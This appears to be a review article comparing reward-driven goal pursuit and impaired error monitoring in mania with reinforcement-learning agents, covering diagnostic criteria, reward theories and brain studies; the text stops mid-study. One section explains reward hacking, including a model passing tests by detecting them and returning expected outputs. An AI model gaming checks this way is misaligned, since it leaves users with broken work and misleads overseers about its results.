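# Reward-driven goal pursuit without self-correction in mania and in reinforcement learning agents

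## What mania is, and how reward trains an artificial agent

Mania is a state of abnormally elevated or irritable mood, with raised energy and activity, severe enough to disrupt a person's life or put them in hospital. It is the defining feature of bipolar I disorder. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer program by reward. The program acts and receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the program so that higher-scoring actions become more likely. Engineers first used these methods mostly on games and robots, and now also use them on the language models behind chatbots and software agents.

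One influential theory of bipolar disorder holds that people prone to mania respond too strongly to rewards and goals, so success leads them to strive more. Programs trained on reward can also keep pursuing a goal well after the results stop justifying it, and fail to detect signs that something has gone wrong. How deep the resemblance goes depends on details of both the illness and the training.

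### A manic episode

Psychiatrists diagnose mania from what patients do and report, and preferably from relatives' accounts as well. StatPearls (2026), a clinical reference work, notes that no biomarker or brain scan can yet help diagnose it. Clinicians use the criteria in either the American Psychiatric Association's DSM-5-TR or the World Health Organization's (WHO) ICD-11.

The DSM-5-TR criteria, as the psychiatrist Coryell, in *Bipolar Disorders*, sets them out, start with a mood that is persistently elevated, expansive or irritable, together with increased activity or energy. Both must last a week, or less if the patient needs hospital care. The patient must also show at least three of the following, or four if the mood is only irritable:

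- inflated self-esteem or grandiosity
- less need for sleep
- more talk than usual, or pressure to keep talking
- racing thoughts, or speech that leaps from idea to idea
- distractibility
- more goal-directed activity, or physical restlessness
- heavy involvement in activities likely to end painfully, such as buying sprees or foolish investments

The episode must also cause severe impairment, include psychotic features such as delusions, or lead to a hospital stay. Clinicians have to rule out other causes, since stimulants, corticosteroids and an overactive thyroid can produce similar symptoms.

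Any three of the seven symptoms are enough, so two people can both qualify without sharing any of them. Grandiosity and reckless spending, which matter most for a comparison with machines, are typical of mania but not required. Raised energy or activity is required, but that rule is fairly new. Under the older DSM-IV and ICD-10, a change of mood was enough to meet the entry requirement. *Bipolar disorders in ICD-11* (Angst, Ajdacic-Gross and Rössler, 2020) cites an earlier study in which 810 of 3,618 patients with major depression qualified as bipolar under the old DSM rule but not under the new one.

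The criteria in *Mania*, by Lenihan, Ruble and Jamison, also require a noticeable change from the person's usual behaviour. Talking fast and sleeping little therefore don't count as signs of mania in someone who has always done so.

Lack of insight, meaning poor awareness of being ill, is common in mania but is not one of the seven listed symptoms. Coryell describes manic patients who plunge into high-risk activities without seeing the possible harm and who tend to believe they are in their best mental state. Because lack of insight is not part of the definition, the evidence for it has to come from studies of patients rather than from the diagnostic manual.

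### Hypomania, euthymia and the types of bipolar disorder

Hypomania has the same symptoms as mania, but is shorter and milder. Under the DSM criteria, it must last at least four consecutive days, and the change must be visible to other people but not cause marked impairment or require hospital care. If there is any psychosis, the diagnosis is mania. Some people do well in this state. Coryell mentions energy, creativity and confidence, and Angst and colleagues a greater capacity for work.

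The threshold for hypomania is partly a matter of convention. The ICD-11 requires "several" symptoms over "several days", whereas the DSM gives numbers, and the ICD-11 is less strict about how the person's functioning must change. Angst and colleagues applied both definitions to 475 people from a long-running study in Zurich. Of these, 48 met the ICD-11 definition of hypomania and 15 met the DSM-5 definition, but only ten met both. Agreement on mania was much better, with 29 and 25 people meeting the respective definitions and 23 meeting both. The loose threshold for hypomania in people also makes "hypomanic" an imprecise label for a machine's behaviour.

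Between episodes, a person with bipolar disorder may be in euthymia, which Alloy and Abramson (2010) define in *The Role of the Behavioral Approach System (BAS) in Bipolar Spectrum Disorders* as a normal mood, neither depressed nor manic or hypomanic. Researchers like to test people in this state because the results are less likely to be a by-product of their current mood.

One manic episode is enough for a diagnosis of bipolar I disorder. Most people with the diagnosis also have depressive episodes, but the DSM does not require them. Angst and colleagues cite pooled epidemiological data in which 109 people had mania alone and 323 had both mania and depressive episodes. Bipolar II disorder requires at least one hypomanic episode and at least one major depressive episode, with no history of mania.

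People within these categories differ widely. Episodes last from a few weeks to six months. Some people have a handful in a lifetime and others have four or more in a year, and a manic episode can include depressive symptoms. WHO's *Bipolar disorder* (2025) estimates that 37 million people, about one in 200, live with the condition, many of them facing stigma, and stresses that recovery is possible. Nobody knows the exact cause. Coryell puts heritability at 70 to 90%, and stressful events often precede episodes, but StatPearls reports that researchers have found no single fault in the brain's chemical signalling that explains the illness, so a theory based on reward can explain at most part of it.

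### The behavioural approach system

The reward theory starts from a scheme by the psychologist Jeffrey Gray, summarised in *Behavioral addictions in euthymic patients with bipolar I disorder*. Gray proposed that one brain system produces fight, flight or freezing in response to threat, a second inhibits behaviour when punishment is likely, and a third, the behavioural approach system, drives movement towards rewards and goals. Seeing a reward can activate this third system, as can expecting to reach a goal. Alloy and Abramson propose that it is oversensitive and easily destabilised in bipolar disorder. In their account, striving and success overactivate it, leading to energy, optimism and excessive goal pursuit, while definite failure or loss shuts it down, leading to depression. The system is a hypothesis about how several brain structures work together, so a brain scan cannot simply locate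 it. In *Temporal Dynamics of Reward Dysfunction in Psychiatric Disorders*, Zou, Yang and colleagues (2026) consider the most defensible claim to be that reward sensitivity rises and falls with mood state, especially in mania and hypomania, and that regulation is unstable.

### Reinforcement learning from the beginning

In reinforcement learning, an agent is whatever makes the decisions, and its environment is everything it interacts with. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives the standard vocabulary. At each step, the agent is in some state, such as a robot's position in a maze, and takes an action, such as turning left. Its policy is the rule that maps states to actions. After each action, the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. Training aims to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time.

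The discount factor sets how much a later reward counts compared with an immediate one. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86 now, and one that arrives after 17 steps is worth 0.84. With a factor of zero, the agent considers only the next reward. The value of a state is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from there onwards if it keeps to its policy.

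Agents have to learn these values from experience, and most of the methods for doing so use the reward prediction error: the reward received, plus the discounted value of the state the agent has reached, minus the value it had assigned to the state it left. Suppose an agent leaves a state valued at 10, receives a reward of 4 and arrives in a state valued at 8, with a discount factor of 0.9. Then

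4 + (0.9 × 8) − 10 = +1.2

The move turned out better than the estimate. The learning rule therefore raises the old estimate by a fraction of the error. If that fraction (the learning rate) is 0.1, the value goes from 10 to 10.12. Written in general form, with η for the learning rate, r for the reward, γ for the discount factor and s′ for the next state, the rule is

V(s) ← V(s) + η[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

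*From Classical to Quantum Reinforcement Learning and Its Applications in Quantum Control* (2026) calls the quantity in brackets the temporal difference error and dates the method to work by Richard Sutton in 1988. If the same move keeps earning the same reward and the next state keeps its value, the estimate gradually rises towards 11.2, where the error is zero. Even a high reward produces no error if the agent fully expects it. This is one reason the error interests psychiatrists, some of whom treat mood as a running average of recent errors. Another is its link to dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. Zou and colleagues describe dopamine as strongly implicated in reward prediction errors and in motivated action, but warn that it is not simply a pleasure signal.

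An agent can derive its policy from value estimates, but policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. They make an action more likely if it led to more reward than a baseline, and less likely if it led to less. The baseline is often a learned estimate of expected reward, in which case these methods also compare reward with expectation.

Designers often make such an agent take risks deliberately. An agent that always picked the action with the highest estimated value might never correct an estimate that was too low for another action. Murphy describes a common fix, in which the agent acts at random with some small probability. A move that looks reckless during training may therefore be just a result of this setting. The word "episode" can also mislead, since in reinforcement learning it means one run of a task from start to finish and has nothing to do with mood.

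### How language models learn from text and then from reward

A language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. The developer first trains it on enormous amounts of text, adjusting the weights so that it predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) more accurately. The resulting model can continue almost any kind of document, including ones in which people boast, double their bets or admit that they were wrong. It can therefore produce confident or reckless text before any training with rewards.

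Developers usually go on to train the model on examples of good answers, and then with reward. In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token or the whole reply, and the policy is the model itself. If the result can be verified, a program computes the reward by checking the final answer to a mathematics problem or running the code that the model wrote. When quality is a matter of judgement, people compare pairs of replies, and a second network learns to predict which reply they would prefer. Its prediction is then used as the reward. When the model works as an agent, issuing commands or making purchases over many steps, the reward may arrive only at the end, as one number for the whole sequence.

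Once a language model is in use, its weights normally stay fixed. Praise from a user or profit from a purchase becomes part of the context, the text that the model receives as input, and so affects what the model does next. This influence ends with the session unless the developer stores the record and feeds it back in, whereas success during training changes the weights and has a lasting effect. Human learning does not divide neatly in this way, because people's brains go on learning while they act.

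Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at different points in training. Because each checkpoint's weights are fixed, a researcher can give the same task to the checkpoints from just before and just after a stage of reward training and attribute any systematic difference to that stage. This is the nearest counterpart to a "change from usual behaviour", and it is a better-controlled comparison than a clinician can make with a patient.

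### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

Designers can seldom measure exactly what they want, so they use a proxy reward, which scores something they can measure. For example, a team that wants working software might reward a model for passing automatic tests. Software that passes the tests usually works, but a model can also pass by detecting which tests are running and returning the expected outputs, which leaves the software useless. Getting a high proxy reward in a way that defeats its purpose is called reward hacking. Murphy illustrates the general problem with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment, in which an agent rewarded for making paper clips turns the whole world into a paper clip factory because the user forgot to forbid it.

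In such a case, the learning rule has worked correctly. The reward was higher than expected, so the prediction error was positive and the update made the trick more likely next time. To correct the behavior, someone has to add information that the score does not contain. Reward hacking differs in this way from an ordinary mistake, such as a wrong answer that earns a low score, which training tends to remove without further help.

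### The question in three parts

Mania and reward-trained agents may resemble each other in their behaviour, in its cause, and in the remedies that work. Each resemblance needs separate evidence, because one does not imply the others.

Only some behavioural signs of mania can apply to an artificial agent, which does not sleep, for example. Researchers can measure whether an agent raises its stakes or widens its goals without good reason, whether its stated confidence matches how often it is right, and what it does after a loss. These measurements do not show what an AI feels, or whether it feels anything. A model that writes that it is thrilled has produced text that its training made likely, and behavioural tests cannot establish whether any feeling accompanies that text.

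Similar behaviour can come from quite different mechanisms. *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Prasad, 2026) describes a "mania" setting for small agents that move around a grid containing hazards such as lava. The setting reduces an agent's reward when few of the hazards are in its view. Agents with the setting off never died, but at the strongest setting they stayed close to the lava and their death rate reached 70%. This behaviour looks reckless, and Prasad links the setting to oversensitivity to reward, but the agents were responding normally to a penalty that the experimenter had added for staying away from danger. When nobody designed an agent to be reckless, the cause has to be found, and candidates include the proxy reward, the text the model first learned from and the context it is working in.

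Comparing remedies is another way to check whether mania and its counterpart in artificial agents share a cause, though a weaker one than it may seem. Removing the penalty ended the manic behaviour of Prasad's agents. Doctors have no equivalent step, and treat acute mania with drugs such as lithium, which takes four to ten days to work. Some measures would help in both cases. Coryell advises patients who tend to overspend to hand their finances to a trusted relative, and a company can cap what its software agent can spend. But a spending cap limits the damage from almost any kind of overspending, so its success in both cases would be little evidence of a common cause. A remedy is informative only if it acts on the proposed mechanism and would fail if that mechanism were absent.

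## How reward and success drive goal pursuit in mania

The reward theory proposes a chain of causes. In someone with an oversensitive behavioural approach system, a reward or the chance of one raises energy and confidence. The person then sets harder goals and works harder for them, and this grows into the symptoms of mania. Each step is a separate claim, and the evidence is much better for the start of the chain than for the middle.

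### From a reward to a manic episode

The approach system is thought to make people more active, energetic, confident and sociable when they see a reward. The psychologists Depue and Iacono began this line of work in 1989 by observing that these effects closely resemble the symptoms of mania. They proposed that mania occurs when the system's output is high enough.

*Identity in bipolar disorder* (Ironside, Johnson and Carver, 2020) divides the system into inputs, outputs and sensitivity. An input is a cue of possible reward, such as the smell of coffee. The output is the burst of activity and confidence that follows. Sensitivity is how readily and how strongly an input produces an output. For example, two people can both like the smell of coffee, but only one of them goes to get a cup. The theory attributes vulnerability to mania to sensitivity, and does not require that people prone to mania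 encounter more rewards than others.

In 2008, Urosevic, Abramson, Harmon-Jones and Alloy proposed a vulnerability–stress version of the theory, in which a highly sensitive approach system leads to an episode only in combination with a relevant event. Relevant events include obstacles and insults as well as success and striving, because frustration can activate the approach system in the form of anger. This would explain why some manic people are irritable rather than elated. *Goal pursuit* (2024) cites two studies in which people with bipolar disorder responded to a blocked goal by pursuing it more.

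It is sometimes unclear whether an event is an obstacle, which should activate the system, or a definite failure, which should shut it down. A bank's refusal to lend, for example, might count as either. Unless researchers classify such an event before they see how the person responds, the theory can explain either reaction.

Alloy and Abramson propose that symptoms make further activating events more likely, so the chain can repeat. *How to study psychological mechanisms of mania?* (Glas, Koenders and colleagues, 2024) describes how an activated person seeks out rewarding situations and pays more attention to signs of reward. For example, someone who sleeps four hours a night and has started three projects has more successes and frustrations to react to.

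### Who becomes ill

Researchers usually measure reward sensitivity with Carver and White's 1994 questionnaire. It measures how hard people pursue goals, how enthusiastic they become after rewards, and how much they tend to seek fun without regard to the consequences. People with bipolar disorder score high on it even in remission.

The best test is to follow people who are not yet ill. Alloy and Abramson did this with people who had high or moderate scores for reward sensitivity and no history of bipolar disorder. Of the high scorers, 15.4% developed a bipolar spectrum disorder, about three and a half times the 4.4% rate among moderate scorers. Still, about 85% of the high scorers did not develop one during the study. The spectrum includes bipolar I and II and cyclothymia, a long-running alternation of milder highs and lows. *Risk for bipolar spectrum disorders associated with positive urgency*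 cites a later study in which higher sensitivity also predicted a shorter time to first onset.

Sensitivity also predicts how the illness develops. Among people already diagnosed, those with higher scores were more likely to have another hypomanic or manic episode, and tended to have it sooner, after accounting for initial symptoms. People whose cyclothymia or bipolar II disorder later progressed to a more severe disorder had higher initial scores than those whose illness did not progress.

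The questionnaire may simply measure mild mania, since it asks people how driven and excitable they are, and mania consists largely of being driven and excitable. Excluding anyone with a past episode partly answers this objection, but some high scorers may have been in an early stage of the illness that no interview would detect. The prospective studies establish that high sensitivity comes before the diagnosis, but it is harder to tell whether it is a cause of the illness.

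### Goals reached and goals pursued

Life events are difficult to study as possible triggers of mania because mania itself produces so many of them. A person who is becoming manic may propose marriage or found a company, and the worst symptoms will then seem to result from the event. *Social and environmental variables as predictors of mania* (Johnson and Weinberg, 2022) reviewed 30 longitudinal studies. For recent life events, the review focused on research that used detailed interviews to exclude events the illness might have caused.

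The initial study of goal attainment followed 43 people with bipolar I disorder over two years. Their manic symptoms increased after events such as getting married, having a child or completing a degree, but their depressive symptoms did not. Researchers found the same pattern in 125 people with bipolar I disorder and in 68 people with milder bipolar spectrum disorders. Pleasant events in general did not have this effect, so the event apparently has to be something the person was working towards. Losses and other negative events predicted depression but not mania.

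Working toward a goal may be enough to trigger hypomania, even before any success. Alloy and Abramson report that 42% of undergraduates with bipolar spectrum disorders developed a hypomanic episode during the week of their final exams, compared with 4% of people with the same disorders who had no exams that week. Few of the students could have had their results by then, so success was probably not the trigger.

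Goal striving may not account for all of this very large difference, since students also sleep badly during finals. In one study of 101 people that Johnson and Weinberg describe, events that cause sleep loss predicted a rise in hypomanic symptoms, while more general disruption of schedules did not. The event studies do not cleanly separate the effects of goals from those of lost sleep. A new baby, for example, is an attained goal but also disrupts sleep for months. Most of these studies also measured how far symptoms rose rather than whether a full episode occurred, because manic episodes in bipolar I disorder are typically about a year apart and a small study will record only a few.

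### Confidence, ambition and effort

According to the theory, energy and confidence rise and goals grow between the event and the episode. A daily monitoring study that Johnson and Weinberg cite gives some support for the rise in energy. After some initial progress towards a goal, people with bipolar disorder became more active and energised than controls did. The findings on confidence that Alloy and Abramson cite come from people prone to hypomania, not from patients. Even after researchers account for current symptoms, success affects these people's thinking more strongly, and doing well at one thing leads them to expect to do well at others.

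In patients with bipolar I disorder, setting new goals and spending more time on them predicted an increase in manic symptoms over the following months. This is the closest thing to a direct test of whether goal pursuit leads to mania, but more goal-directed activity is itself a symptom of mania. An early study with wearable motion sensors found that increased movement was an excellent signal of an approaching manic shift, but that doesn't mean the movement caused the shift. Similarly, patients who take on new goals months before a manic episode may already be ill when they set them.

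Johnson and Carver's Willingly Approached Set of Statistically Unlikely Pursuits measures ambition with questions about goals that hardly anyone achieves. Moakes (2016), in *Dominance Motivation, Goal Pursuit, and Mania in Bipolar Disorder*, reviewed 13 studies of people's own goals, several of which used this questionnaire. In samples of 214 and 233 undergraduates, those with more hypomanic traits were more likely to want popular fame. The correlation was 0.39 in both samples, which means the two measures shared about 15% of their variation. The correlation with financial ambition was weaker, at 0.14 and 0.23. In the larger sample, hypomanic traits were almost unrelated to ambitions for family life or for the well-being of the world, so the students were not simply rating every goal highly.

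Eight of the 13 studies recruited students, and Moakes considers the evidence preliminary. In the sample of 214, only a small share scored high enough to count as being at high risk of mania. Still, studying students who have never been ill has an advantage, because their desire for success can't be an attempt to regain what they lost to the illness. People can lose jobs and relationships because of bipolar disorder, and patients who badly want success may be trying to get them back.

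Studies conflict on whether people with bipolar disorder are more ambitious than others. *Goal pursuit* cites a study in which people with the disorder reported setting high goals, and Alloy and Abramson report that euthymic patients are more perfectionist, self-critical and intent on goals than controls. But in *Bipolar disorders and creativity*, Tse, Johnson and colleagues (2025) gave the fame and money questions to 44 people with bipolar disorder and 69 without it in Hong Kong. The two groups' averages were almost the same (15.67 and 15.29), and the analysis favoured no difference by about four to one. All the participants regularly wrote or painted, and people who do so may be ambitious whether or not they have bipolar disorder, which could hide a difference.

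The results may also depend on how specific the questions are. In *Dysfunctional Cognition in Individuals With an Increased Risk for Mania*, people at higher risk did not agree more with broad beliefs about attaining goals, but they did score higher on a scale with more specific statements, such as ones about having new goals.

Experiments that measure effort rely less on self-report. In one described by Ironside and colleagues, euthymic people with bipolar I disorder sorted cards faster than healthy controls when speed earned them money. In another, people solved increasingly difficult anagrams, either to win money or to avoid losing it, while researchers recorded their brains' electrical activity. As they prepared for hard anagrams that could win them money, people with bipolar spectrum disorders had more left frontal cortex activity than controls, which the researchers took as a sign of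 engagement. The groups did not differ on easier anagrams for reward or on hard anagrams to avoid a loss. Results were similar in undergraduates at high risk of mania.

Tse and colleagues also tested effort, giving people a choice between squeezing a hand grip for a larger payment and doing nothing for a smaller one. They found no difference between the groups in sensitivity to the money or the effort, so the extra willingness to work may depend on the task or on who takes part.

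None of these tasks captures escalation, where each success leads a person to raise the stakes. *Neural signatures of risk-taking adaptions across health, bipolar disorder, and lithium treatment* (2025), an imaging study, comes closer. It found that people with bipolar disorder, and people at risk of it, adjusted their risk-taking less in response to reward outcomes than others did. The researchers offer this as a model of how reward may prime escalation. But if every win simply led people to raise the next bet, these groups would have adjusted their risk-taking more than others did.

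### What brain imaging shows

If the approach system is oversensitive, the brain's reward regions should respond more strongly to rewards. Most studies look at the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain that receives dopamine and becomes active both when people expect a reward and when they get one. In a standard task, participants see a cue showing how much they can win, press a button as fast as possible to win it, and then see the result. Researchers can compare the brain's response to the cue with its response to the result.

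One of the most awkward findings for the theory comes from patients scanned during mania. *The dopamine hypothesis of bipolar affective disorder* (Ashok, Marques and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which Abler and colleagues (2008) scanned manic patients, patients with schizophrenia and healthy controls. In the controls and the patients with schizophrenia, the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, was more active when a reward arrived than when it did not. This difference was weaker in the manic patients. Their midbrain area that supplies the striatum with dopamine also responded more to cues for no reward, so its responses to those cues and to cues for a high reward differed less.

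One interpretation is that the manic brain fails to register missing rewards more than it overreacts to rewards. A person with mania might see promise everywhere but not notice disappointing results. Ashok and colleagues similarly suggest that mania involves a deficit in processing prediction errors. But the study by Abler and colleagues that found a weaker response to results was small, its patients were taking medication, and two later studies did not replicate the finding. The later studies did agree that the striatum responds normally to reward cues in mania, and they also found a stronger response in the frontal cortex.

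Studies of euthymic patients have had conflicting results. Among the studies of bipolar I disorder that Ashok and colleagues list, two found a stronger striatal response to reward cues than in controls and two found no difference. Three found a stronger response to task outcomes, two found no difference and one found a weaker response. A stronger response may also appear in only part of the task. *Allostasis as a Conceptual Framework Linking Bipolar Disorder and Addiction* describes a study in which 21 patients had more striatal activity than 20 controls while waiting for money but not when receiving it, whereas *Misperceiving Momentum* reports more activity at both points.

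Pooled data do not support the simple prediction either. The meta-analysis *Altered brain activation during reward anticipation in bipolar disorder* found that euthymic patients expecting a reward had less activity than controls in the striatum but more in the orbitofrontal cortex, which represents how much a reward is worth.

In *Reward-Related Brain Function as an Endophenotype in the Mood-Psychosis Spectrum*, Barendse, Bilder and colleagues (2026) scanned 127 patients with bipolar or psychotic disorders, 66 controls and 51 close relatives of patients, and found no difference between the groups in the striatal response to reward cues. Opposite effects in the two kinds of disorder could have cancelled out. Because the study excluded anyone with acute mania, the result is evidence against a permanent difference, but not against one that appears only during manic episodes.

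Some researchers now focus on the prefrontal cortex instead. In January 2025, a team at the University of Pittsburgh reported that greater activity in the left ventrolateral prefrontal cortex while people expect a reward is a promising marker of future mania. Raeder, Arora and colleagues, in *Neural Markers of Reward Valuation and Impulsive Decision-Making in Mania Risk*, also describe this activity as elevated in people at risk, but consider the mechanisms still unclear. The difference may reverse when people learn the result. *Trajectory of aberrant reward processing in patients with bipolar disorder* (2022) reports a weaker prediction-error signal in ventrolateral prefrontal areas in 80 patients in remission than in 60 controls, and activity there did not predict who would relapse.

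### The dopamine hypothesis

According to the dopamine hypothesis, mania comes from too much dopamine activity and bipolar depression from too little. The idea dates to the 1970s and came from the effects of drugs rather than from measurements of the brain. Ashok and colleagues review the evidence. Amphetamine, which increases dopamine, causes mania-like symptoms in healthy volunteers. Some patients with Parkinson's disease have become manic on levodopa, which the body turns into dopamine. Drugs that block dopamine receptors reduce mania, and some of these drugs had larger effects than lithium in a pooled analysis of 68 trials with 16,073 participants.

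Most of these drugs also act on brain chemicals other than dopamine, so the clearest evidence comes from comparing two forms of one drug, clopenthixol, which have the same atoms in a different arrangement. The form that binds strongly to dopamine receptors helps against mania, while the form that binds weakly does not.

Direct measurements are scarcer and support the dopamine hypothesis less well. Two small studies found a higher density of dopamine receptors in patients with psychotic mania, but researchers found no such difference in mania without psychosis. In one of the studies, receptor density was related to the severity of psychosis but not of mania. At the time of the review, nobody had measured dopamine release during a manic episode. If depression comes from too little dopamine, it is also odd that dopamine-blocking drugs can relieve bipolar depression, as dopamine-boosting drugs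 can.

Dopamine neurons signal reward prediction errors in brief bursts, whereas a manic episode lasts for weeks, so a high level of dopamine is not the same as a large prediction error. A raised background level might amplify the bursts or make them harder to detect. The weak contrast that Abler and colleagues found looks more like the second effect, but we cannot tell from the drug evidence which happens.

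Drugs can also trigger mania through mechanisms other than dopamine. Park (2026), in *From Pharmacological Trigger to Manic State*, sorts the drugs that can trigger it by five mechanisms: dopamine, the neurotransmitter glutamate, disturbed sleep and body clocks, stress hormones, and immune signalling. In a group of 372,696 primary-care patients, those who took glucocorticoids, which are synthetic stress hormones, developed mania at more than four times the rate of untreated patients with the same diseases. Patients can become manic on these drugs without first succeeding at anything. Park suggests that all five mechanisms converge on one brain network, which includes the striatum, but describes this as untested. The reward theory therefore explains at most how some episodes begin.

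### How strong each link is

Reviewers disagree about how much of the theory to keep. In *Reward Processing in Mood Disorders and Schizophrenia*, Nusslock, Mittal and Alloy contrast blunted responses to reward in major depression with heightened ones in bipolar disorder. Zou and colleagues defend a narrower claim, that the heightened responses depend on mood state. This fits the imaging evidence better because it allows for normal or blunted responses outside mania and hypomania.

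It fits the questionnaires less well, because people's scores on those change little with their mood. Both could be right if the questionnaires measure a lasting readiness to react and the scans detect the reaction only while it is happening. To find out, researchers would have to test the same people when manic and when well. Ashok and colleagues considered the lack of such studies a critical limitation.

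The evidence is strongest for the link between self-reported sensitivity and later illness, because prospective studies have examined it in people both before and after diagnosis. The link from goal events to rising manic symptoms is nearly as well supported. Three prospective studies in patients support it, and the effect is specific to goals and to mania, although lost sleep may explain part of it.

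The evidence is thinner for the later steps. Patients become more active after early progress, but the evidence for growing confidence comes from people prone to hypomania, and much of the evidence for extreme ambition comes from students. The study by Tse and colleagues counts against greater ambition and effort as general features of the disorder. Glas and colleagues reviewed 84 experiments on psychological theories of mania and found that most dealt with sensitivity to reward, while few examined how people set goals or what they do after reaching them. The evidence that harder goals cause full mania is weaker still, because the harder goals may be its first symptoms. The idea that an overactive striatum drives the whole process has the weakest support.

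## Which parts of error monitoring fail in mania

A person in a manic episode can lose money on one scheme after another and stay confident about the next. Strong responses to reward might explain why they start such schemes, but not why they carry on after several have failed. A common suggestion is that mania impairs error monitoring, which means noticing one's own mistakes or bad outcomes and adjusting to them. Error monitoring involves several abilities, and a person can lose one and keep the others.

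Error monitoring can fail at four levels, called here detection, outcome, adjustment and insight. Suppose someone means to buy 100 shares, types 1,000 by mistake, and then sees the price fall. They may notice the slip as soon as they press the key (detection), register the loss when it appears on the screen (outcome), trade more carefully the next day (adjustment), and realise that they are in no state to be trading (insight). Researchers can look for these levels in AI agents as well as in patients. One level can fail while others work. For example, a gambler may feel every loss keenly and still raise the next bet, in which case pointing out the losses again will not help much.

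### Detecting a slip

Psychologists study error detection with electrodes on the scalp. The electrodes record a brief dip in voltage over the front and middle of the head within about a tenth of a second of a person pressing a wrong button. This dip, called the error-related negativity, comes too early to be a response to feedback. Seow, Benoit and colleagues (2020), in *A dimensional investigation of error-related negativity (ERN) and self-reported psychiatric symptoms*, describe it as a well-validated and reliable measure of error processing. Its main source is probably the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes.

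What a smaller dip would mean is less clear. *A network analysis of affective and motivational individual differences and error monitoring* describes two families of theories. In cognitive theories, the dip reflects a mismatch between the intended and actual responses, or a conflict between right and wrong responses that are active at the same time. Other theories link the dip to emotion and motivation. A small dip could therefore mean that someone failed to detect an error, or detected it but didn't much mind.

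Suzuki, Menkes and colleagues (2025), in *Response Monitoring Theta-Band Activities Across Emotional Contexts in Schizophrenia and Bipolar Spectrum*, recorded the signal in 33 people with bipolar disorder, 33 healthy controls and 32 people with schizophrenia or a related disorder. In each of 300 trials, participants saw a row of five arrows for about a fifth of a second and had to click in the direction the middle one pointed, which is hard to do quickly when the others point the opposite way. The experimenters adjusted the display time so that everyone made enough errors to analyse. Two further versions used photographs instead of arrows. Participants had to judge whether the middle photograph was neutral or unpleasant in one version, and neutral or pleasant in the other.

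The error-related negativity did not differ between the groups in any version. The researchers also measured theta power, the strength of the brain rhythms (four to eight cycles per second) that make up much of the error signal. With unpleasant photographs, the bipolar group had less theta power than controls after errors, but not after correct responses. With arrows or pleasant photographs, the groups did not differ significantly. If people in high spirits overlook their mistakes, a deficit should appear more with pleasant photographs than with unpleasant ones. But the participants' ratings suggest that the pleasant photographs did not affect their feelings as much as intended.

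This is weak evidence that detection is intact in mania. Suzuki and colleagues recruited people by diagnosis, not current mood, so the results are about bipolar disorder in general rather than mania specifically. Earlier studies had consistently found a smaller error-related negativity in schizophrenia, but this one did not, so it may have missed real differences. The researchers also used a strict significance threshold (p < 0.01). At that threshold, a simple comparison of two groups of 33 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.85 standard deviations, which is large by the usual standards in psychology, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Most of the patients were taking medication, and limited evidence suggests that lithium and newer antipsychotics strengthen the signal, so the drugs could have hidden a deficit.

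Earlier findings conflict. Seow and colleagues cite reports of a smaller signal in bipolar disorder, while Suzuki and colleagues describe the research as sparse and inconsistent. One study they cite as finding a smaller signal tested patients with recent-onset psychosis. Suzuki and colleagues' exploratory analysis also suggested that a history of psychosis may matter more than whether the diagnosis is bipolar disorder or schizophrenia. A smaller signal in some bipolar samples could therefore reflect psychosis more than mania.

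The signal may also be a poorer guide to psychiatric symptoms than researchers once hoped. Seow and colleagues measured it in 196 people, mostly students, and found no significant relationship with scores on any of nine questionnaires about symptoms such as anxiety, depression and impulsivity. The study did not include a mania questionnaire.

### Registering a bad outcome

About a quarter of a second after people learn how a choice turned out, the electrodes pick up a similar dip, the feedback-related negativity. The dip is larger when the outcome is worse than expected and small or absent when it is better. According to one influential theory, the signal is a reward prediction error with its sign reversed. If so, a smaller dip than usual after a loss would suggest that the loss had registered as less bad than it was.

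In *Better Than I Thought*, Mason, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2012) looked for this pattern in students prone to hypomania who had no psychiatric history and took no psychiatric drugs. They screened 652 students and analysed 15 each with low, medium and high scores for hypomanic traits. The students played a card game in which a circle, a square and a triangle each signalled a different chance of winning (20%, 50% or 80%), and they had to work out which shape went with which chance. They bet between 3 and 23 pence on each card and then saw whether they had won or lost.

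The high scorers had a smaller dip than the low scorers after both wins and losses. Mason and colleagues concluded that people prone to hypomania are extra sensitive to rewards and discount punishments, but their results support the first claim better than the second. When they predicted students' trait scores from both responses, only the response to wins was a significant predictor (p = 0.031, compared with p = 0.749 for losses). Together, the two responses explained 14% of the variation in scores.

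High scorers made worse bets in the first of the four blocks but then caught up with everyone else. The experiment could not have revealed a lasting failure to learn, because the researchers excluded four students for not learning the odds, two of them low scorers and two high scorers.

Ryu (2013), in *Dysfunctional reward learning in bipolar disorder*, tested 24 manic patients, 20 euthymic patients and 24 healthy controls. Participants saw a cartoon face whose mouth was either 11.5 or 13 millimetres long and had to say whether the mouth was short or long. Correct answers earned money three times in five for one mouth and one time in five for the other, but participants were not told this. The mouths are hard to tell apart, so people who have learned from the rewards start to favour the better-paid answer when they are unsure. The strength of that bias measures learning.

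In the first 100 trials, the bias averaged 0.19 in controls but 0.04 in manic patients and 0.05 in euthymic patients. The feedback signal was less negative in both patient groups than in controls. Neither measure differed significantly between the groups in the second and third blocks. The patients learned which answer earned more reward, but more slowly than controls.

Ryu's task had no losses, so it can't show whether manic patients overlook them. The analysis of the brain signal used only correct answers to the better-rewarded mouth. Euthymic patients had the same early deficit, so the results do not link it to mania in particular. Within the manic group, the signal changed more during the task in patients with more severe symptoms, so mood may have had some effect. Medication is another possible cause, because all the patients were medicated and the manic patients were on an average antipsychotic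 dose equivalent to 830 milligrams of chlorpromazine, a drug that blocks dopamine. However, Ryu found no correlation between dose and either measure.

People with a flattened signal may still care about a bad outcome. In *Altered behavioral and electrophysiological responses to social fairness in manic and euthymic* (Ryu, Ha and Cho, 2021), 24 manic patients, 20 euthymic patients and 30 controls played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money. The other player either accepts the offer or rejects it and leaves both with nothing. Participants received offers of half, three-tenths or one-tenth of the money. They believed that the offers came from a person in another room, but a computer generated them.

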